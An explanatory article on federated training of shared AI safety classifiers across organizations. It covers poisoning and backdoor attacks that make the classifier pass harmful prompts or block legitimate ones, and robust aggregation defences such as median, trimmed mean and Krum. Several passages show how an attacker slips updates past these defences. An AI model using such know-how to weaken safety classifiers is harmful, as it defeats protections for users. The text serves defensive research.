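# Can pooled safety training across many organizations resist poisoned contributions?

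## What is pooled safety training, and how can a participant poison it?

In pooled safety training, several organizations train one safety classifier together while keeping their data private. A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts, outputs or agent actions as harmful or harmless so that a system can block the harmful ones. It usually works beside a larger AI system such as a chatbot. Each organization uses its own prompts and logs to compute changes to the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and shares only those proposed changes. Early work on the underlying technique, federated learning, focused on phone keyboards. Most of the evidence on how bad contributions affect federated learning comes from image recognition, word prediction and similar tasks, which are quite different from training a safety classifier shared by rival companies.

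Such a classifier can make two kinds of error. It can miss harm, as when a request for bomb-making instructions passes because the user framed it as a scene in a novel. It can also block harmless use, as when a nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a painkiller gets a refusal. Classifiers typically produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold for blocking, so reducing one error tends to increase the other. Wrongful blocking is easy to underestimate. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks about ten harmless prompts for every harmful one it receives.

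The case for pooling is that each organization sees only the abuse aimed at its own product. A bank's assistant attracts fraud, a coding tool attracts requests for malware, and a new trick for slipping past a classifier may do the rounds on one service before it reaches the next. A classifier trained on everybody's logs could learn from all of this. But the logs hold customers' private conversations, contracts or privacy law may forbid handing them over, and competitors have reasons of their own for not showing each other where their products fail. (How much pooling gains in practice depends on how far the participants' data differ.)

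### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term federated learning at Google and proposed the method that still serves as the default, federated averaging or FedAvg. A coordinator runs the training and the participants do the computing. With ten organizations, one round goes like this:

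1. The coordinator chooses who takes part. With millions of phones it draws a random sample; with ten organizations it can simply take all ten.
2. It sends each participant the current classifier, with parameters wₜ.
3. Each participant trains that copy on its own labelled prompts, often passing over them several times, and ends up with slightly different parameters.
4. Each participant subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it now has. The difference, Δ, is its update, and the update is all it sends back.
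5. The coordinator averages the updates, giving each participant a weight in proportion to its amount of data, and adds the result to the shared classifier.

If participant k has nₖ examples and all m participants together have n, the new parameters are

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (n₁/n)·Δ₁ + (n₂/n)·Δ₂ + … + (nₘ/n)·Δₘ

An organization with 50,000 of the pool's 200,000 examples therefore has a quarter of the influence on the result. The next round starts from wₜ₊₁, and the coordinator runs as many rounds as it thinks worthwhile.

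Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks sometimes fails to produce a usable network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each network on its own 600 images. The average of a pair performed badly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the coordinator starts every round by sending out one common model.

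The formula has no check on its inputs. The coordinator never sees the examples and so can't count them, which lets a participant gain influence by overstating its example count, nₖ. The 2016 paper mentioned participants that send corrupted updates but treated them as beyond its scope.

### How one participant outweighs nine

Suppose ten participants hold equal amounts of data, so each update counts for one tenth, and consider a single parameter. Nine honest participants each propose to raise it by 0.02. If the tenth did the same, the parameter would rise by 0.02. If the tenth instead sends −0.18, it cancels the other nine updates, which add up to 0.18, and the parameter doesn't change. If it sends −0.38, the total is −0.20, so the parameter falls by 0.02.

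The same arithmetic works for all the parameters at once. The tenth participant can make the average equal any change U by submitting ten times U minus the sum of the other nine updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. Weighting by data therefore doesn't prevent the attack, since a participant with 1% of the weight only has to multiply by a hundred. The proof assumes that the attacker knows what the others are about to send, a large advantage that a real company would rarely have.

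A participant can do a good deal of damage without accounting for the others' updates. If one of ten participants wants to make a change U and sends ten times U, the average is U plus nine tenths of the mean honest update. The attacker's change is applied in full, and most of the honest training survives. This is a nuisance for an attacker who wants to wreck the classifier, but close to ideal for one who wants it to work normally except in one respect. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack based on this kind of scaling.

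A coordinator that checks for size can easily spot an update ten times larger than usual. The simplest defence shrinks any update above a set size, which stops attacks that rely on oversized updates. It doesn't stop harmful updates of ordinary size, which are a harder problem.

### Sharing updates instead of examples

If the organizations sent their labelled prompts to one place, the coordinator could read a sample from each, correct labels, throw out a suspicious batch and train again. An update can't be inspected or corrected this way, because it is a long list of numbers, possibly millions, and nobody can tell from it which prompts produced it or whether any did.

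A malicious participant can attack in two ways. In *data poisoning*, it runs the prescribed training on bad examples. In *model poisoning*, it writes the update itself or trains in whatever way suits the attack. Model poisoning can require far fewer compromised participants. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to get the attacker's chosen word half the time with model poisoning, compared with 400 for data poisoning.

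This loss of visibility gives participants real but incomplete privacy. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple model with one input per word, an update can reveal exactly which words a user typed. It is harder to recover data from the updates of larger networks, especially when they are summed over many examples. Organizations with sensitive logs may therefore also want secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the combined update. The coordinator then cannot check even the size of a single contribution by ordinary means.

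### Ten organizations or ten million phones

Researchers divide federated learning into cross-device training, where the participants are phones and other gadgets, and cross-silo training, where they are organizations. Pooled safety training is cross-silo. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey from a workshop at Google, puts the typical number of organizations at 2 to 100 and the number of devices at up to ten billion. A phone will probably take part in training a given model once, under no lasting identity. An organization has a name, is nearly always available, and can take part in every round, so the coordinator can keep a record of its past behaviour.

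Having few participants also helps an attacker, who needs to control fewer of them to reach a given share. Controlling a quarter of the roughly one billion phones with Google's keyboard installed would take 250 million phones, while controlling a quarter of a pool of eight organizations would take two organizations. In a pool of ten, even one malicious participant makes up 10% of the total, which would be an extremely pessimistic assumption for phones.

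Researchers disagree about how worried organizations should be. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argued that the research literature exaggerates the danger. In their tests with organization-style pools, data poisoning had no effect on the shared model's accuracy, even under plain averaging. They considered model poisoning unlikely in such pools because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) similarly argues that adversaries are less likely to compromise an organization than a phone.

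The first half of that argument is an experimental result, but the second half is a judgement about how companies behave. That judgement may well be right for hospitals or banks with a common interest in a good model, but it is little help in predicting what happens if a participant does turn malicious. In the phone-scale tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, model poisoning by one participant in ten thousand cut accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4% under plain averaging. More recently, *XFED* (2026) tested a range of model-poisoning attacks with 1% to 30% of participants malicious, including in an organization-style setting that used shopping records, and found that they severely damaged FedAvg.

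These results are compatible. Bad data fed into honest training seems to reduce overall accuracy only a little in a small pool, while a hand-made update can reduce it a lot. But Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks on overall accuracy, which is the wrong measure if the attacker wants one kind of harmful prompt to get through.

### Kinds of bad contribution

The simplest kind of poisoning is an untargeted attack, in which a participant tries to make the classifier worse at everything. Any decent test set would immediately reveal a collapse in accuracy, and the coordinator could restore the previous week's version. A loss of a point or two is harder to trace to a participant. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider untargeted attacks the most important kind for deployed systems because they affect many users and can go unnoticed for a long time.

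A backdoor is a narrower attack that plants a hidden behaviour in the model. The behaviour appears only on inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger, and the model otherwise works normally. In a safety classifier, the trigger might be an odd phrase, and the classifier would label any request containing it "harmless", however dangerous the request. The trigger can also be a natural feature of the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier mislabel cars with racing stripes without altering the pictures. By analogy, a text backdoor could cover a whole subject, such as every question about one toxin. Ordinary testing will miss a backdoor unless the test inputs happen to include the trigger.

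Poison can also make the classifier block too much. A participant might teach it that prompts naming a competitor's product are scams, that posts in a certain dialect are abusive, or that discussion of some political movement is extremism. Other organizations' users then have legitimate prompts and posts blocked. This is probably the easiest attack to deny, because honest organizations also disagree about what to block. A children's education service and a harm-reduction charity will label the same question about drugs differently in good faith. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, describes how differences between participants' data help attackers, who can exploit skewed updates to steer the shared model.

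Some bad contributions involve no attacker. An organization may hire careless labellers, label its logs with an old classifier and pass on that classifier's mistakes, or have a bug in its training code. The term "Byzantine participant", borrowed from the study of computer networks, covers any participant that may send anything, for any reason. Blanchard and colleagues include stalled machines and skewed samples as well as sabotage. The cause makes little difference to how the coordinator detects a bad contribution, but the coordinator should contact a careless partner about the problem and remove a hostile one.

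Finally, an honest organization can pass on poison that its own users planted, because users' prompts become training data. A group that wants certain content blocked can report it in bulk as abusive, and one that wants content let through can flood a service with disguised examples that labellers will mark as safe. The organization then trains correctly on this data and submits its update in good faith. Contracts and professional maintenance don't prevent this, because nobody has broken a contract or hacked anything.

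### What the attacker may know and control

A defence can only be judged against a stated attacker. In the usual description, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues spell out, the attacker completely controls one or more participants, including their data, their training procedure and the update they submit, and can change tactics from round to round. The attacker doesn't control how the coordinator combines updates or how honest participants train.

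Assumptions about what attackers know vary more. Blanchard and colleagues assume the worst case, in which attackers know the combining rule, see the honest updates and coordinate with each other. A guarantee that holds against such attackers also holds against weaker ones. A defense can fail if it underestimates what attackers can do. The attack in *XFED*, for example, needs no collusion, so a coordinator can't count on spotting attackers by looking for similar updates.

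Shejwalkar and colleagues examined the possible combinations and concluded that only two are realistic. In one, the attacker cannot see the model and can only plant bad data before training. In the other, the attacker sees the current model and adapts its updates as training goes on. Both translate easily to a safety classifier. A malicious user who plants bad data in a company's logs is roughly in the first position. A malicious member organization is in the second because the coordinator sends it the current classifier every round, so it can privately test its attack as often as it likes before submitting anything.

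Most of this research also assumes an honest coordinator. Blanchard and colleagues take the central server to be reliable, and McMahan and colleagues concede that some trust in it is necessary. Work on privacy often weakens the assumption to a "semi-honest" coordinator, which does its job correctly but tries to learn what it can about participants' data. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) also considers a malicious coordinator that sends different participants different models and infers things about their data from their responses. The assumption matters even more for poisoning, because a dishonest coordinator can edit the classifier directly instead of having to get a bad update past the combining rule. With a handful of competing companies, choosing who runs the server is therefore part of the security design, and the choice is awkward if the obvious candidate is one of the competitors.

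### Where industry stands in late 2026

AI companies have begun to cooperate more on safety, though not on joint training. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that Nvidia started, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for reporting AI security incidents and near misses, modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Contributors to the draft include Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that more than 120 organizations backed the plan and that members would work to deadlines. Cybersecurity Dive gives the example of 72 hours for notifying customers. The alliance has since moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation.

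SAFE might also publish reusable tests and detection rules, the closest the proposal comes to a common classifier. To guard against poisoning, a company can read a detection rule and reject it before adopting it, but it can't do the same with one tenth of a set of averaged parameters.

On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Two senators have nonetheless proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information on certain grave risks. Later that month, news emerged that the three companies planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027 without government oversight. It would probably cover testing before release,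 incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are still undefined (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

These plans cover incidents and standards. Published accounts of them don't mention organizations training a safety classifier together, and no consortium that does so is publicly known, though a few companies could easily have a private arrangement they haven't announced.

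## How do the median and the trimmed mean limit a bad participant?

One participant can take over federated averaging because its influence on the result grows with the size of its update. Blanchard and colleagues proved that no set of fixed non-zero weights prevents this. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the coordinator would have to know which participant to give it to. A rule that tolerates bad participants must therefore cap the influence of any one update, however extreme it is. Such rules are called robust aggregation rules, and the median and the trimmed mean are the simplest.

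### The two rules on a single parameter

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard analysis of both rules. Suppose m participants each send an update covering d parameters.

- The *coordinate-wise median* takes, for each parameter separately, the median of the m proposed values. If m is even, it takes the midpoint of the two middle values.
- The *coordinate-wise trimmed mean* needs a setting β, a fraction below one half. For each parameter, the coordinator drops the βm largest and the βm smallest values and averages the (1 − 2β)m that remain.

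In these basic forms both rules count every participant once, however much data it has.

Suppose seven participants each propose a change to one parameter. Five are honest and propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.04. Two attackers each propose −10. The mean of all seven is about −2.11, so the parameter moves a long way in the wrong direction. The median is the fourth value in order, 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the two lowest and two highest values, leaving 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average about 0.97.

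If the attackers instead send 0.9, the same value as the lowest honest participant, the median is still 1.0 and the trimmed mean is still 0.97. Both rules depend on the order of the values, and the two attackers occupy the bottom two places either way. They therefore have the same effect on both results as when they sent −10, but are harder to detect. A coordinator reviewing the submissions afterwards will notice the −10s at once but has no reason to question a 0.9.

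In this example, the attackers can push the median only as far as 1.0 or 1.1, and the trimmed mean only as far as 0.97 or 1.1. In general, if fewer than half the participants are bad, the median stays within the range of the honest values, because there aren't enough bad values to fill either side. The same is true of the trimmed mean as long as the coordinator drops at least as many values from each end as there are bad participants. If it drops only one from each end in the example, a −10 remains and the result is −1.2. The coordinator therefore has to guess an upper limit on the number of attackers before using the trimmed mean, which it doesn't have to do for the median. If it guesses too high, it discards honest values unnecessarily.

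Keeping the result between honest values gives less protection when the honest participants disagree. Suppose they propose −0.5, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, an average of 0.1, and both attackers send −0.5. The median is then −0.1 and the trimmed mean about −0.17. Most honest participants proposed raising the parameter, but both methods lower it, even though nobody sent an unusual number. An attack called A Little Is Enough works this way on every parameter at once. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) describes the attacker as sending the honest mean minus a chosen multiple of the honest standard deviation, so that its updates blend into the natural variation.

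### How large the remaining error is

Yin and colleagues worked out how much damage is left once a coordinator uses one of these rules. Let a be the fraction of bad participants and n the number of examples each participant holds (in the formula for federated averaging, n was the pool's total). The error is the distance between the parameters that training ends with and the best possible ones. Leaving out constants, it is of order

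- a/√n + 1/√(nm) for the trimmed mean,
- a/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n for the median.

The 1/√(nm) term is the ordinary sampling error from having nm examples in total, and it would be there even without attackers. The a/√n term is the error that attackers add. An honest participant's own estimate is off by about 1/√n, so an attacker can be off by about that much without standing out, and the damage grows with the share of participants who do this. The median's extra 1/n term arises because the median of a lopsided set of values differs from its mean.

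With ten participants, two of them bad, and 10,000 examples each, a/√n is 0.2/100 = 0.002 and 1/√(nm) is about 0.0032. The trimmed mean's total is 0.0052, and the median adds 0.0001. On the same scale, a pool of ten honest participants would get 0.0032, and an organization training alone would get 0.01. So the pool with two attackers still has about half the error of training alone. If the share of attackers stays the same, only more data per participant reduces their part of the error. With 1,000 participants, 200 of them bad, a/√n is still 0.002. Yin and colleagues proved that no other method can improve on the order of these two terms.

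These figures show how the error scales. They aren't error rates, and nobody should read 0.0052 as half a percent of prompts. The constants could be large, and the result rests on assumptions that a pool of companies wouldn't meet:

- Every participant's examples come from the same distribution, and everyone has equally many.
- In each round a participant sends the exact gradient (the direction in which its loss rises fastest) over all its data. Under federated averaging it sends the outcome of a whole stretch of local training.
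- The loss is smooth and strongly convex, which means shaped like a single bowl. Neural networks don't satisfy this, and for them there is a weaker result, discussed below.
- Extreme gradient values are rare. The median needs bounded skewness, and the trimmed mean needs the stronger condition that large values become exponentially unlikely.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) say that the conditions on extreme values are hard to verify and unlikely to hold in practice.

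The number of parameters, d, is a bigger problem, because the full bound for the trimmed mean multiplies everything by d. For a classifier with a million parameters, 0.0052 becomes about 5,200, which is too loose to rule anything out. The median's bound also grows with d, and its theorem applies only under a condition that includes the term √(d·log(…)/(m(1 − a))), which must stay below one half. With a = 0.2 and the unknown constants inside the logarithm set to 1, even a model with one parameter would need about 200 participants, so ten companies training a neural network fall far short.

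The rules may still work in such a pool, but this theory doesn't guarantee it. The bound is loose partly because of the proof and partly because of the rules themselves. Zhu and colleagues point to known results that both rules have a worst-case error that grows with the square root of d, because small errors in many parameters add up. They propose rules from high-dimensional statistics that reduce this dependence but need more computation in their basic form.

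In experiments, the two rules do much better than the bounds suggest. Yin and colleagues split 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 40 machines and corrupted two of the machines by relabelling each digit y as 9 − y. The corrupted machines then trained normally, so their updates were moderate in size. With plain averaging, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. With the median it was 87.2%, and with the trimmed mean 86.9%. This test was about as favourable to the rules as it could be, because the attack was mild, the model was small, and the data were divided randomly.

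### Krum and the geometric median

Rules that work parameter by parameter can miss an update that is small in every parameter but large as a whole, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out. For example, a shift of 0.001 in each of a million parameters has a total length of 1. Two other well-known rules therefore compare whole updates.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, selects one participant's update and discards the rest. An obvious way to select would be to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That works against one attacker but fails against two. One sends something enormous, which drags the centre of all the updates to some remote place, and the other submits that centre and wins. Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. If the coordinator expects up to f bad participants, it goes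 through these steps:

1. For each update, find the m − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. This is the update's score.
3. Apply the update with the lowest score.

In the seven-participant example f is 2, so each value has three neighbours. When the attackers send −10, the two honest values of 1.0 have the lowest score (0.02) and Krum returns 1.0. When the attackers send 0.9, three values equal 0.9 and are one another's neighbours. Each has a score of 0.01, so Krum returns 0.9. Sending a value close to the honest ones helps the attackers here because Krum selects values from tight clusters.

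| The two attackers send | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2.11 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 1.09 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

The honest average is 1.04 in every row. The plain mean does well in the bottom two rows because averaging is a good rule unless a participant sends an extreme value.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum moves the model in roughly the right direction if there are at least 2f + 3 participants and the honest updates are not too noisy. With ten participants and f = 2, their formula requires the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient to be less than a sixth of the gradient's length. Near the end of training, the gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise remains, so the noise condition eventually fails. They therefore guarantee only that training reaches an "almost flat"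 region.

Using one update per round also discards every other participant's work. Multi-Krum instead averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, and practitioners tend to prefer it. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof of Multi-Krum's robustness.

The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

z = the point that minimizes ‖z − Δ₁‖ + ‖z − Δ₂‖ + … + ‖z − Δₘ‖

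The geometric median is the point z that minimizes the sum of its distances to the participants' updates. The ordinary mean minimizes the sum of the *squared* distances, which gives distant updates a stronger pull. Without the squares, every update pulls on z with the same strength however far away it is, so a minority can't outweigh a majority by submitting extreme updates. With a single parameter, the geometric median is just the median. With more parameters, it can differ substantially from the coordinate-wise median. If three participants propose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which cancels everybody's change, while the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). No simple formula gives the geometric median in general, so the coordinator approximates it by repeatedly averaging the updates, adjusting their weights each time.

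### Four participants, or six

Researchers mostly test these rules with 20 to 100 simulated participants. A pool of AI companies might have four or six members. At that size, some of the rules become identical and others lose their guarantees.

With four participants, the median and the trimmed mean with β = 25% are the same calculation. The median is the midpoint of the two middle values, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the remaining two. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) note this in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, a study of four simulated aircraft operators. Malkani tested aggregation rules on medical data from four to six hospitals or regions and confirmed the match in all 500 runs compared. The two rules also match with six participants when the coordinator drops two values from each end. A small pool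 that compares them to see which is safer may therefore get identical results.

The number of bad participants that each rule's standard conditions allow falls quickly:

| Participants | Median, trimmed mean, geometric median | Krum | Bulyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Bulyan, which uses Krum to choose candidates and then trims them, needs 4f + 3 participants. The 2017 proof for Krum requires 2f + 3, and Blanchard and colleagues left open whether that condition could be relaxed. Bareilles and colleagues, who count one more neighbour than the original definition does, give a bound that holds whenever fewer than half the participants are bad. The bound is weak with four participants and one attacker, where it allows a squared error of almost nine times the variance of the honest updates.

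Mitra and colleagues note that Krum can be computed with only f + 3 participants, even where its guarantee doesn't hold. They tested it with four operators, two of which multiplied their honest updates by −10. The median and the trimmed mean failed as badly as plain averaging, which is unsurprising with half the pool corrupt. Krum, set for one attacker (f = 1), withstood the attack, probably in large part because of the kind of attack used. With these settings, Krum scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbour. Multiplying two updates by −10 also moves them ten times further apart, so the two honest updates were likely to be the closest pair. If the two attackers had submitted identical updates, the distance between them would have been zero and Krum would always select their update.

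A coordinator may want participants with more data to count for more, but weighted versions of the median bring back some of the trouble with averaging. In the skin-image data that Malkani used, one of six centres holds 53.4% of the training images, so it alone determines a weighted median or weighted geometric median, even when everyone is honest. Malkani tested an attack by that centre, and repeated the training without it to separate the effect of the attack from the loss of the centre's honest data. The rules that depend on data weights lost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy (averaged over the types of lesion) to the attack itself. Rules that counted each centre equally lost 2.3 to 3.8 points to the attack, and another 7.5 to 10.4 because the pool no longer had the centre's honest data.

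A weighted median counts each participant in proportion to the data it claims to have, so a participant that claims more than half the pool's data determines the result. The coordinator can't check these claims, which is a further reason to give each company in a pool one vote instead. However, an attacker who can enrol several identities would then get several votes.

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that these guarantees depend on who takes part in a given round, not on the membership as a whole. Two bad members out of ten are well within the median's limit. But if only four members submit an update one week and both bad ones are among them, they make up half the round and the guarantee no longer holds. A trimmed mean that always drops the two highest and two lowest values would have none left to average.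 A coordinator can easily prevent this by requiring a minimum attendance for each round.

The hospital and aircraft studies had about as many participants as a pool of AI companies would, but they have little else in common with one. Mitra and colleagues trained a network with 30,018 parameters on simulated engine data, and Malkani's models were even simpler. Neither study involved text, and a safety classifier built on a language model would typically have millions of parameters or more.

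### What exactly is guaranteed

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, put the guarantee behind all these rules into one inequality. Let F be the rule's output when f of the m participants are bad, and let x̄ be the average of the honest updates. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if, whatever the bad participants send,

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖Δᵢ − x̄‖² over the honest participants)

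The output thus stays close to the honest average, relative to how much the honest updates differ from one another. κ (kappa) measures the quality of the rule, and lower is better. In the seven-participant example, the honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.10. In the three attacks shown, the trimmed mean missed the honest average by at most 0.07 and Krum by as much as 0.16.

No rule can get κ below f/(m − 2f). For example, suppose that of seven participants, five send 0 and two send 1. If the two are attackers, the honest participants agree perfectly and the rule must return 0. If the two are honest and two of the zeros came from attackers, the honest average is 0.4. The coordinator sees the same seven numbers in both cases, so it must return 0 in the second case too. The squared error is then 0.16 and the honest variance is 0.24. Their ratio is ⅔, which is f/(m − 2f) for f =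 2 and m = 7.

For ten participants, this minimum is 0.125 with one bad participant, 0.33 with two, 0.75 with three and 2 with four. With five there is no guarantee, because half the pool could be lying. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, the trimmed mean is near the minimum when attackers are few. For the median, the geometric median and Krum, κ stays around 1 or higher (ignoring constants) even with a single attacker, because their results can differ from the average of perfectly honest updates.

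Over many rounds, errors in the updates carry over into the trained model. Allouah and colleagues proved that training with a robust rule reaches a point where the honest participants' average loss is nearly flat. The remaining slope depends on κ and on how much the honest participants' data differ, and further rounds don't remove it. For a neural network, a flat point isn't necessarily a good one, because it can be a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, and training should continue. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that attackers can make training stall near a saddle even when the coordinator uses a robust rule. Their remedy is to add random changes of a carefully chosen size to the parameters so that the model moves away from the saddle.

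All of these results concern distances between parameters, or a loss averaged over the honest participants' data, so they don't guarantee how the classifier will handle a particular prompt. If the pool has 100,000 examples and ten of them concern one toxin, a classifier that gets all ten wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. An attacker who wants the classifier to fail only on those ten may need just a small change to the parameters, well within the distance the guarantee allows, which leaves room for a backdoor.

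A rule that matches the honest participants' average exactly will also reproduce any mistake they all make, such as mislabeling the same kind of prompt.

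## What happens when honest organizations hold different data?

Organizations gain most from pooling when each sees different abuse. But robust aggregation limits the influence of updates that differ from the rest, so it also suppresses updates from honest participants with unusual data.

### What the organizations gain

The closest test of this gain so far is FGLGuard, a safety classifier for multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents work on a task by sending each other messages. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning*, trained it across simulated companies, which they call operators. It works like this:

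1. Each operator turns every completed task into a graph, with a node for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's messages reach another. A fixed text encoder converts the messages into numbers.
2. Each operator trains a small network of about 500,000 parameters on tasks labelled safe or unsafe. The network gives every agent a risk score. A penalty, (μ/2)·‖w − wₜ‖² with μ = 0.01, discourages the operator from moving its parameters w far from the shared ones, wₜ.
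3. The coordinator takes a weighted average of the results and starts the next of 40 rounds.
4. At the end, the coordinator sets the threshold that catches the most unsafe tasks while blocking at most 10% of the harmless ones in the operators' validation data.

The table gives detection scores on three public benchmarks. A score is the chance that the classifier rates a random unsafe task as riskier than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

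| Training | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator alone (average) | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.584 |
| All data in one place (an earlier detector, G-Safeguard) | 0.695 | 0.810 | 0.676 |
| Plain federated averaging | 0.705 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| FGLGuard | 0.726 | 0.895 | 0.680 |

Federated training clearly beat each operator training alone. Its lead over training on pooled data is harder to interpret, because pooled training already uses all the operators' data. Differences in model design or training are a likelier explanation than federation itself, and the 0.004 lead on AgentDojo is meaningless with only 47 test tasks. The four operators held random shares of the same benchmark, so they gained from having more data rather than different data.

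A second test bears more directly on the case for pooling. Yu and colleagues set up eight operators, two in each of four domains: the three benchmarks and a set of attacks hidden in tool output. The shared classifier and one trained on the pooled data both scored 0.998 on the tool attacks. They scored 0.673 and 0.662 respectively on Agent-SafetyBench, 0.797 and 0.798 on R-Judge, and 0.589 and 0.619 on AgentDojo, which remained difficult even with pooling. Classifiers trained on a single other domain averaged only 0.54 to 0.57, so an operator could not simply use a classifier from another domain.

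These results depended on giving each domain equal weight, a rule that would also reward a false participant for registering under a new domain. When Yu and colleagues weighted operators by size instead, the score rose to 0.704 on Agent-SafetyBench, the largest domain, but fell to 0.713 on R-Judge and to 0.519, close to guessing, on AgentDojo.

Differences in labels did more damage than differences in domain. In the most extreme split, half of the operators had no unsafe tasks, so they could fit their own data perfectly by calling everything safe. Most of the benefit of collaborating disappeared, even with no attacker. Plain federated averaging fell to 0.522, and FGLGuard's penalty raised this only to 0.578, while pooled training stayed around 0.70.

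FGLGuard is a real safety classifier, but Yu and colleagues tested it with simulated organizations and report no test with a malicious operator in either the main text or the supplement. The "planted attackers" in some of their benchmarks are bad agents inside the systems that the classifier monitors. FGLGuard combines updates with a weighted mean, which one participant can override. A dishonest operator could also falsify the validation scores that the coordinator uses to set the threshold.

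In a smaller study, *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, Jayathilaka (2025) tested detection of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Jayathilaka divided 407 training prompts among three participants. One held about 90% harmless prompts and another about 90% malicious ones. The paper describes the third participant's data as balanced in one place and 90% malicious in another. Each participant trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and the coordinator averaged their parameters in each of ten rounds.

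The federated classifier and one trained on the pooled data both got all 102 test prompts right, so the test can't show whether federation reduces accuracy. The test is also too small to measure wrongful blocking, because a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on the test's 51 harmless prompts. Jayathilaka reports no score for participants training alone, so the study doesn't show that collaborating helped. It also included no attackers.

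### How robust rules discard rare knowledge

Suppose one of ten organizations has seen a new way of disguising harmful requests. Its data push one parameter of the classifier up by 1. The other nine have no examples of the trick and propose no change. The mean is 0.1, so the shared classifier starts to learn the trick and can learn more in later rounds. The median and a trimmed mean that drops two values from each end are both 0.

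If three of the ten organizations have seen the trick, the mean is 0.3. The trimmed mean drops two of the 1s and two of the 0s, leaving one 1 and five 0s, which average 0.17. The median stays at 0 until five organizations have seen the trick, and by then an early warning is of little use.

In real training the other nine values would scatter around zero, so a single high value would move the median slightly. The median would move by the same amount whether the company behind that value had ten thousand examples of the new trick or barely enough to put its value on the high side.

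A better rule can't avoid this loss. Two honest dissenters look the same as two attackers, so a rule that fully withstands two attackers must ignore two members who disagree with the other eight, even if those two have seen something important.

Robust rules can also exaggerate a narrow majority. If five of nine organizations push a parameter up by 1 and four push it down by 1, the mean change is 0.11 but the median is 1. If five companies wanted to block a kind of drug question and four wanted to allow it, the median would move that parameter as far as if all nine had wanted to block it.

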